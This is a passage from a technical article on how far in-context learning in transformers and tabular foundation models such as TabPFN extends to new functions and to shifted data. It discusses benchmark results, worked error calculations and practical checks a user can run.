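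For comparison, they repeated a set of ten such pairs 20 times, so that the model could find the query earlier in the prompt and copy its label. Llama did far better on this version, so the strange format was not the obstacle. Llama-2-7B showed the same contrast.

To check that the classification wasn't too hard, they trained a GPT-2 model on tasks of the same kind, and it learned to solve them. They take this as evidence that Llama failed mainly because the task was new to it. But GPT-2 worked with a table of 10,000 vectors of only 20 numbers each, whereas in Llama's version the label depended on the first 30 of 4,096 numbers, and nothing in the prompt indicated which ones mattered. GPT-2 didn't have to find the relevant numbers, and it had a whole training run to learn what kind of rule to expect.

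For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the coordinates vary independently with variance 1 and the prompt contains 200 examples, as in the retrieval version, with 20 in each class. A simple learner could average the vectors in each class and assign a new vector to the class whose average it matches best. The true average of a class lies only about 1.5 units from the overall average, but sampling error moves the estimated average by about √(4096/20), or 14 units. This learner would therefore be right about 13% of the time.

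Knowing which 30 coordinates to use would shrink the sampling error to about 1.2 units and give the right answer about half the time. So Llama's result is close to what a sensible method without prior knowledge would achieve. A method that searched for a small set of relevant coordinates might do better, but Llama's failure to do so is weak evidence that it can't learn new functions. Wang and colleagues compared each transformer in their earlier experiments with a model fitted to the same prompt. The same comparison here would show how much an ordinary learner could learn from Llama's examples. A GPT-2 model trained with 4,096-dimensional vectors would also be a fairer control.

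### Sentences with three possible classifications

In the last of these tests, Wang and colleagues checked whether a language model classifies sentences by the criterion that fits the prompt. Each sentence had a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), a type (science, sports or arts) and a location (Asia, Europe or Africa). For each prompt, they picked one of these criteria and replaced its three labels with the strings RqF, IwZ and SdK.

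Two of their examples show how a prompt can reveal the criterion. A sentence about a scientific paper from Finland has the label IwZ, and one about an astronomy workshop in Ethiopia has the label SdK. Both are about science and neutral in tone. They differ only in location, so location must be the criterion, whatever the labels stand for.

As the prompts got longer, accuracy was clearly higher when the answers were scored by the true criterion than by either of the others, even though the scoring favoured the alternatives. For each wrong criterion, the researchers used whichever assignment of strings gave the highest accuracy. They describe the result as the low-test-error preference in a language model.

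This is fair evidence that models select among familiar classifications. But the true criterion fitted every example, so the test doesn't show what a model does when all the options are wrong, which is the case the theorem covers. A further test could label the sentences so that sentiment agrees with 80% of the labels and type with 60%. The measure is also crude, because it counts an answer as right if each correct token is among the model's five most likely. A model that had learned only which three strings were possible could put all of them in its top five and score perfectly on every criterion.

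In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how a network represents the task it has inferred. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples shared a factual relation, and corrupted versions whose examples did not. They then copied part of the network's internal state from the clean run into the corrupted one. Copying 68 to 73 of the state's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying the remaining dimensions restored none. Copying in the state for a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation.

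This is what we would expect if the examples pick out one of many relations the model can already use. It is better evidence for that than accuracy alone, because Tang and colleagues changed the internal state and observed the effect. It doesn't show whether a truly new task would have the same compact form. They also caution that the whole mechanism may be larger than the part they copied.

### Prompts that contain new knowledge

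Llama-3-8B is a small model by current standards. The most relevant recent test of stronger models is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 500 long texts containing knowledge that pretraining should not have covered, and 1,899 tasks that depend on that knowledge. Some texts describe invented things, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others alter real facts or draw on obscure and very recent material.

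To check that the tasks depend on the texts, Dou and colleagues removed the texts, and the solving rate fell below 1%. With the texts, the ten models they tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The researchers conclude that models are still poor at learning from context. But the results also show that models can learn from context, because almost none of the tasks they solved could have been solved from memory.

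The scoring may also understate how well the models grasp the texts. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would solve about 25% of tasks with that many criteria. Some failures also have little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's unsuccessful answers contained formatting errors, often alongside other mistakes.

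CL-bench is less informative about whether models learn *functions* from examples than its description suggests. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces the requirements that CL-bench answers must meet back to the prompt. Explicit statements account for 71.6% of these requirements and implicit examples for 2.0%. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply a stated rule, such as a provision of an invented law, whereas in the regression experiments the model has to find the rule from examples.

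One category of CL-bench does require this, asking models to find patterns in experimental data or observations, or to reason about simulated environments. The ten models solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, about six percentage points less than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues infer that models find it harder to discover rules than to apply them. Prompt length may explain some of the gap, since prompts in this category average 16,700 tokens, against 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, and all the models they compared did worse on longer prompts.

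Within the category, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data but only 16.8% of those with observational data. The first figure is above its overall average, which counts against a general inability to infer rules from evidence. However, the category has only 199 tasks, and its scores varied more from run to run.

Together these results rule out the strongest recognition view, in which a prompt only points to something the model learned in pretraining, because models can use content that pretraining didn't contain. It's still possible that the *operations* they apply to this content are old. A model that applies the law of a fictional country still uses familiar ways of reading statutes and comparing cases. Dou and colleagues similarly describe context learning as combining new knowledge with reasoning abilities that the model already has.

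### One pass or many steps

In the small-model experiments and the Llama tests, the models answered directly. A transformer produces each token in a single forward pass, one run of the data through its layers, and the researchers read the answer as soon as the model had processed the query. The models in CL-bench worked in reasoning mode, so they could write out intermediate steps before answering. The theory behind the low-test-error preference does not include those steps.

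The earlier pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 6, 3 → 12 come from *x* + *x*². A model that could only choose between lines through the origin and quadratics *y* = *wx*² answered about 21.9 at the query 4 instead of 20. A model that can write out intermediate steps could try *x*², find that the outputs exceed the squares by 1, 2 and 3, identify those differences as *x*, and answer 16 + 4 = 20. Each step uses something familiar, so the model could reach this function, which is in neither class, even if its fixed weights favoured familiar functions in every forward pass. A model that reasons in steps can reach any function it can build from known operations and check against the examples.

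Writing out intermediate steps would also help with reversed words. A model that first writes "chat" then only has to spell it backwards. The model could also apply a low-test-error preference in writing, by testing each candidate rule on the examples in the prompt and discarding any that fail.

The practical benefit of this is less clear. When Dou and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of tasks it solved rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The gain was 5.9 percentage points on experimental data, where hypothesis testing should be most useful, but that amounts to at most a dozen tasks. For GPT-5.2, more effort made little difference or hurt in several subcategories. Both settings allowed some reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would have done in a single forward pass.

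Interaction gives a system another source of information, because it can choose what to try next. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments, the player has to work out what to do by acting. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, each environment leaves out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on, and players have to carry what they learn from one level to the next.

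The small transformers and Llama-3-8B had to answer immediately, without trying anything out, so their failures don't establish a limit on what whole AI systems can adapt to.

Success in such a game wouldn't show how a system had adapted, though. It might have learned general exploration strategies during training and selected among them, which would be the reuse of pretraining functions at a higher level. Or it might have built rules for each game that resemble nothing in its training. ARC Prize records the moves and reasoning traces of each run, so researchers can see which rules a system proposed and when it dropped them. It is harder to tell whether those rules were new to the model, because researchers would need to know what was in its training data.

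## How far can in-context adaptation be trusted when the data shift?

Models perform well when a task has new coefficients within a familiar range, unevenly when the inputs are new, and badly when the rule is unlike any function they learned in pretraining. Users who can't inspect the pretraining data can often still tell which of these has changed since the model last worked well.

(Calculations below without a named source are original.)

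### New coefficients

The experiments on linear functions showed that in-context learning comes close to the best standard methods when pretraining has covered the range of the new coefficients. Naim and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, with *a*, *b* and *x* all between −1 and 1, and then measured its error as they widened the range of *a* and *b*. The third column gives the model's error divided by the error from always answering zero.

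| Test coefficients | Transformer's squared error | Share of the mean squared output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

Least squares recovers all of these lines exactly. Part of the transformer's failure comes from a normalising step before the output, which limits the size of its predictions. But a model that Naim and colleagues trained without this step did no better, with an error of about 36 in the widest range. Training on a wider range changed the size of the errors but not their pattern, and rescaling each prompt's outputs before prediction didn't change the pattern either. Even within a covered class, large coefficients are a reason for caution.

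### New inputs

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, an early test of input shifts, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared transformers with a simpler network they built. The network processes each example separately, averages the results and combines the average with the query. It therefore ignores the order of the examples, which suits regression because the order carries no information.

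Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers and simpler networks on linear functions of 10 inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. They then moved the mean of every input to 2, which they called a mild shift, or to 4, a severe one. Under the mild shift, the transformers got gradually worse while the simpler networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither could learn from the prompt. The models that did best on familiar inputs were not reliably the best on shifted ones, so a ranking on familiar data is a poor guide to which model will handle a shift better.

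Even the mild shift is large, since only about one training input in four million lies as far from the origin as a typical shifted input. Training therefore hardly constrains what a network does with such inputs.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, worked out how the failure happens in a single attention layer with the softmax. In their set-up, every input is one of *K* perpendicular vectors, and the prompt contains each of them equally often. The layer predicts with a weighted average of the example outputs. If *α* is its score for an example whose input matches the query, and *β* its score for any other example, the matching examples together get the weight

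$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+(K-1)\,e^{\beta}}$$

The full formula allows a different *β* for each non-matching input. Training raises *α* and lowers *β*. With four vectors and a gap of 5 between the scores, the matching examples get 98% of the weight, so the layer in effect copies the right output.

Replacing the training vectors with new ones changes the scores. If the new vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, the scores are equal and each vector gets a quarter of the weight. The layer then predicts the average of the four outputs whatever the query is, and its squared error is 75% of what it would be if it always predicted zero. Deng and colleagues found that this can also happen when the new vectors span the same space as the training vectors, if the query points in the training vectors' average direction. Training teaches the layer to distinguish its inputs, and the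 direction they share doesn't help it do that. But small shifts within the space leave the error about as low as in training.

The number of examples in a prompt can also differ from the number used in training. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) treats prompt length as a separate kind of distribution shift and tests models on up to 100 examples after training on up to 50. Adding examples to a prompt can therefore take a model outside its training conditions, even when the examples resemble those used in training.

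### A rule outside every covered class

Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*², the prompt's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can only fit lines through the origin. With many examples, the best slope and its prompt error are

$$w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^3]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{1/4}{1/3}=0.75,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(x^2-0.75x)^2\big]=0.0125$$

The line accounts for about 94% of the mean squared output, which looks like a good fit. But at *x* = 3 it gives 2.25 instead of 9, a squared error of about 45.6, which is more than 3,600 times the prompt error.

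Error that levels off as examples are added can be a sign of a missing rule. For new inputs between 0 and 1, the line's expected squared error is 0.061 after one example, about 0.014 after ten and 0.0127 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.0125. But a correct model's error would level off at the same value if the outputs contained noise with a variance of 0.0125. Repeated measurements at one input can distinguish noise from a wrong rule, because only the noise varies between measurements.

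The error may even settle above that of the best rule available to the model. According to *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), if the true rule lies outside a prior-data fitted network's training data, the prediction it approaches as examples are added can be arbitrarily far from the best rule it could have used. The pull of familiar inputs, described earlier, could be one cause.

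Another sign is high confidence in the least bad option. Suppose the line-fitting model assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 examples, its 95% interval at *x* = 3 runs from about 2.03 to 2.47, far below 9. More examples only make the interval slightly narrower.

A user who tested these intervals on familiar inputs would probably be satisfied with them. Between 0 and 1, the line is off by more than 0.2 only when *x* is above about 0.96, so roughly 96% of the outputs lie inside the 95% intervals. This good calibration holds only where the examples are, and the intervals are useless at *x* = 3.

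### Rules that change within a prompt

The rule can also change during the period the examples cover, as it might in a dataset of house prices over ten years. Suppose the 60 older examples follow one rule and the latest 20 follow another. The old rule fits three quarters of the prompt, so a preference for low prompt error favours it, even though the query follows the new rule.

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied linear functions whose coefficients drift from one example to the next:

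$$w_i=\gamma\,w_{i-1}+e_i$$

Here *γ* controls how much of the old coefficients carries over at each step, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is a random change. Ordinary linear attention gives every example the same weight. Gated linear attention multiplies the running total by a number *λ* between 0 and 1 before adding each new example, so an example *k* steps back counts *λ<sup>k</sup>* as much as the latest. With *λ* = 0.9, the last 20 examples in the 80-example prompt would get 88% of the total weight instead of 25%.

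Qin and colleagues prove that a gated layer has lower training and test errors than an ungated one on such drifting functions. But discounting old examples loses useful information when the rule stays the same. With *λ* = 0.9, a prompt of any length provides no more information than about 19 equally weighted examples. The proof covers one layer, Gaussian data and gradual drift, so it doesn't show how a large model would handle a sudden change. A user who suspects that the rule has changed can crudely approximate this discounting by leaving out the oldest examples.

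### Tabular models on real data

TabPFN and TabICL, which are used in practice, closely resemble the laboratory models. They make predictions from tables, such as patient records or loan applications. Their developers pretrain them on millions of synthetic datasets. A user then supplies labelled rows as the prompt and gets predictions for new rows without changing any weights. Researchers call such models prior-fitted networks because they learn to approximate the ideal predictor for the synthetic data.

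In that synthetic data, the examples and the queries in a prompt come from the same source, so pretraining does little to prepare the models for queries that differ from the examples. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets with real shifts. On five of the seven datasets made up of ordinary tables, accuracy improved or fell by at most 4.4 percentage points. On the other two, heart disease and types of forest cover, it fell by 15.6 and 83.5 points respectively. The remaining seven datasets contained images or texts that another network had turned into numbers, and accuracy on these fell by 1.5 to 27.9 points.

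Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, found smaller losses when they compared nine models on three datasets. In one dataset, the prompt described American voters outside the South and the queries described voters in the South. ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060. It fell most when the models predicted high blood lead levels in children from households at a different level of poverty than those in the prompt. Unlike Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, they found that the models that did best on familiar data also tended to do best on shifted data. However, ROC-AUC only measures ranking, so a model can keep a high score while its probabilities become badly wrong.

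Losses like these could come from the network's imperfections, from too few examples or from rules that the synthetic data don't contain. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate these sources. They start from the error above that of someone who knows the true rule of every task, and split it as follows (with simplified names for the terms):

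$$\text{excess}=\text{coverage}+\lambda\,(\text{network}+\text{context}+\text{mismatch})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{outside}$$

- *λ* (unrelated to the one in gated attention) is the share of real tasks that the synthetic data could have produced.
- Coverage is zero only if the synthetic data can express every real task.
- The network term is the gap between the network and the ideal predictor for the synthetic data.
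- The context term is the error that even the ideal predictor makes because the prompt is finite.
- Mismatch is positive when real tasks are more often of the kinds that the network handles poorly.
- The last term is the network's extra error on tasks that the synthetic data can't produce, compared with the closest task they can. It is negative if the network generalises well beyond its training.

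Hülskamp and colleagues found that the network term was small in a setting where they could approximate the ideal predictor with a slow sampling method. They say it is still an open question how large the terms linking synthetic to real tasks are. A tabular model can therefore be almost ideal for its synthetic data while nobody knows how much of its error on real tables comes from missing rules.

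The model's uncertainty only partly fills this gap. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that prior-data fitted networks predict a range of possible outputs but don't indicate how certain the average is. If a model predicts that a house will sell for between 250,000 and 350,000 euros, the range may be wide because similar houses sell at different prices or because the prompt contains few similar houses. Their method estimates the uncertainty about the average from the network's predictions. This estimate probably can't reveal whether the network is unable to represent the true rule.

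### Does broad pretraining cover most practical tasks?

The laboratory failures may come from artificially narrow pretraining. Nobody would deploy a model trained only on lines, and a model pretrained on millions of varied datasets may rarely meet a rule it can't approximate. TabPFN provides some of the best evidence for this view. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, notes that TabPFN's synthetic pretraining carries over to time-series forecasting with only light preparation of the data. TabPFN also competes with well-tuned specialised networks on graphs when it is given features that summarise each node's neighbours. The modest losses on most of the ordinary tables also support this view.

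This argument is persuasive for queries that resemble the examples but much weaker for queries outside their range, because broad coverage doesn't determine which of the model's functions is correct there. Suppose pretraining included both *y* = *x*² and a function that equals *x*² up to 1 and then continues as a straight line with slope 2. Both fit every example between 0 and 1, but at *x* = 3 the first gives 9 and the second gives 5. More examples from the original range can't distinguish them, so the prediction depends on which function was more common in pretraining.

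Strong benchmark results can also overstate coverage. Rezaee cites evidence that some results of language models on tables can't be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark. Models pretrained only on synthetic tables don't have that problem, but Naim and colleagues found the same kind of breakdown under shift in a small model they trained in the manner of TabPFN, using nonlinear functions with 10 inputs.

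### What a user can check

The easiest check is to leave some labelled examples out of the prompt and compare the model's predictions for them with their true outputs. The model needs no retraining, so a user can repeat this with different examples left out. If the user picks these examples at random, the check measures performance only on inputs like those in the prompt. For the line fitted to *x*², it would give an error of 0.0125 and no warning that the line fits poorly on shifted inputs.

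Holding back the examples at the edge of the range works better than a random split. If the prompt keeps only inputs below 0.7, the best slope is 0.525. The mean squared error is 0.003 below 0.7 and 0.091 above it, a thirtyfold increase that a random split would have missed. This test still can't detect a change that begins beyond the last example. It can also miss small losses when few cases are held back. With 100 held-back cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than several of the losses that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

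Plotting the error on held-out examples against the number of examples in the prompt shows whether adding more to the prompt would help. A curve still falling suggests that the model is adapting. A flat curve could mean noise, a rule the model lacks, or a model that has already found the right answer. Testing only a few prompt lengths can mislead, because the error can rise for a while before it falls, as it did at 20 examples in the linear experiments. The curve applies only to the kind of input in the held-out set.

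A simple model fitted to the same examples shows whether a better prediction was available. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes, a standard method that assumes nearby inputs have similar outputs. They used the default settings for both. These are their typical errors on two standard test functions with 10 inputs and little noise, as a share of the standard deviation of the outputs:

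| Function | Examples | TabPFN | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | 51% | 1% |
| Griewank | 400 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 38% | 46% |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 10.5% | 34% |

A user with only TabPFN's predictions for the Griewank function would not have known that the data supported far better ones. TabPFN's intervals did reflect its error. With 100 examples, they were on average about 2.3 standard deviations wide, which is roughly right for errors of that size, so a poor fit does not always come with high confidence. Comparing two models' predictions is uninformative when the models share a weakness. A straight line fitted to the *x*² examples would match the line-fitting transformer exactly, and both would be wrong at *x* = 3, so it is better to compare with models of several different forms.

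The most direct check is to test the model on inputs from the range that matters. A single labelled example at *x* = 3 is enough to show that the line is wrong. But labels in that range can be hard to get, since a hospital may not know for months which patients recovered. If the rule itself has changed, only recent outcomes can show it.

Nguyen and colleagues developed a monitor that doesn't need labels for the new data. It briefly retrains the model's final layers to stay correct on some labelled familiar examples while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new batch. These goals conflict if the new batch resembles the familiar data, which keeps the error on the familiar examples high. The error is lower when the batch is different enough to weaken the conflict. The monitor raises an alarm when the error on the familiar examples is lower than in 95% of trial runs with familiar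 batches.

With TabICL, the monitor flagged at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and 71% in the seventh. But it also flagged every batch in two of the seven harmless shifts. With TabPFN, it flagged only 19% of the batches in one harmful shift and 46% in another. Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data to choose the learning rate for each test, though they report similar average results with a fixed rate. The monitor isn't designed to detect a change in the rule linking inputs to answers. If the inputs look the same and only the correct answers have changed, no method can detect the change without labels.

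Disagreement between independently trained networks is another possible warning that needs no labels. Hülskamp and colleagues expect it to grow on tasks that the synthetic data can't produce, because training doesn't constrain the networks on those tasks. But disagreement doesn't reveal errors that the networks share. For example, ten networks that could only fit lines would all predict about 2.25 at *x* = 3.

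### When to change the weights

If adding labelled examples from the new conditions to the prompt lowers the error, the model may not need to be changed. But if the model hasn't learned a function that fits the new data, such examples can increase the error. For a model that can fit only straight lines through the origin, adding the pair 3 → 9 to 100 examples of *x*² between 0 and 1 raises the line's slope from 0.75 to about 1.23. The prediction at 3 improves only to 3.7, while the mean squared error between 0 and 1 becomes seven times as large. A good fit requires a different class of functions, so the user has to change the model's weights or switch to a model that has learned that class.

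Updating the weights often helps but can do damage. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports TabPFN's accuracy for the group it served worst when the data came from one US state and the test from another:

| From → to | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |
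| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |

The average for the worst-served group rose by about 4 points, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the update hurt that group in the one case where the group had been doing fairly well.

Updating a model for new data can also change its performance on the old data. Deng and colleagues prove that further training on shifted inputs lowers their attention layer's error on those inputs to the level it had reached on the original ones. In simulations with two inputs, this training made the layer worse on the original data when one new input pointed almost opposite to the old one, and often better when the shift was small. They found similar patterns in BERT, an older language model, but those tests involved classifying pairs of sentences, not learning from examples in a prompt. These results are a reason to keep a test set from the old conditions and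 run it after every update.

Wider pretraining makes more sense when many future tasks will share the same gap and the developer knows what is missing. In the linear experiments, models could handle functions they had previously failed on once pretraining covered the missing directions. Pretraining for robustness in general may help less. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN pretrained on synthetic data that change over time. On the 14 real shifts, its accuracy on the shifted data was on average 1.4 points lower than the ordinary version's, and all seven harmful shifts remained harmful. Many of these shifts were not changes over time, which suggests that wider pretraining has to match the shift a user faces.
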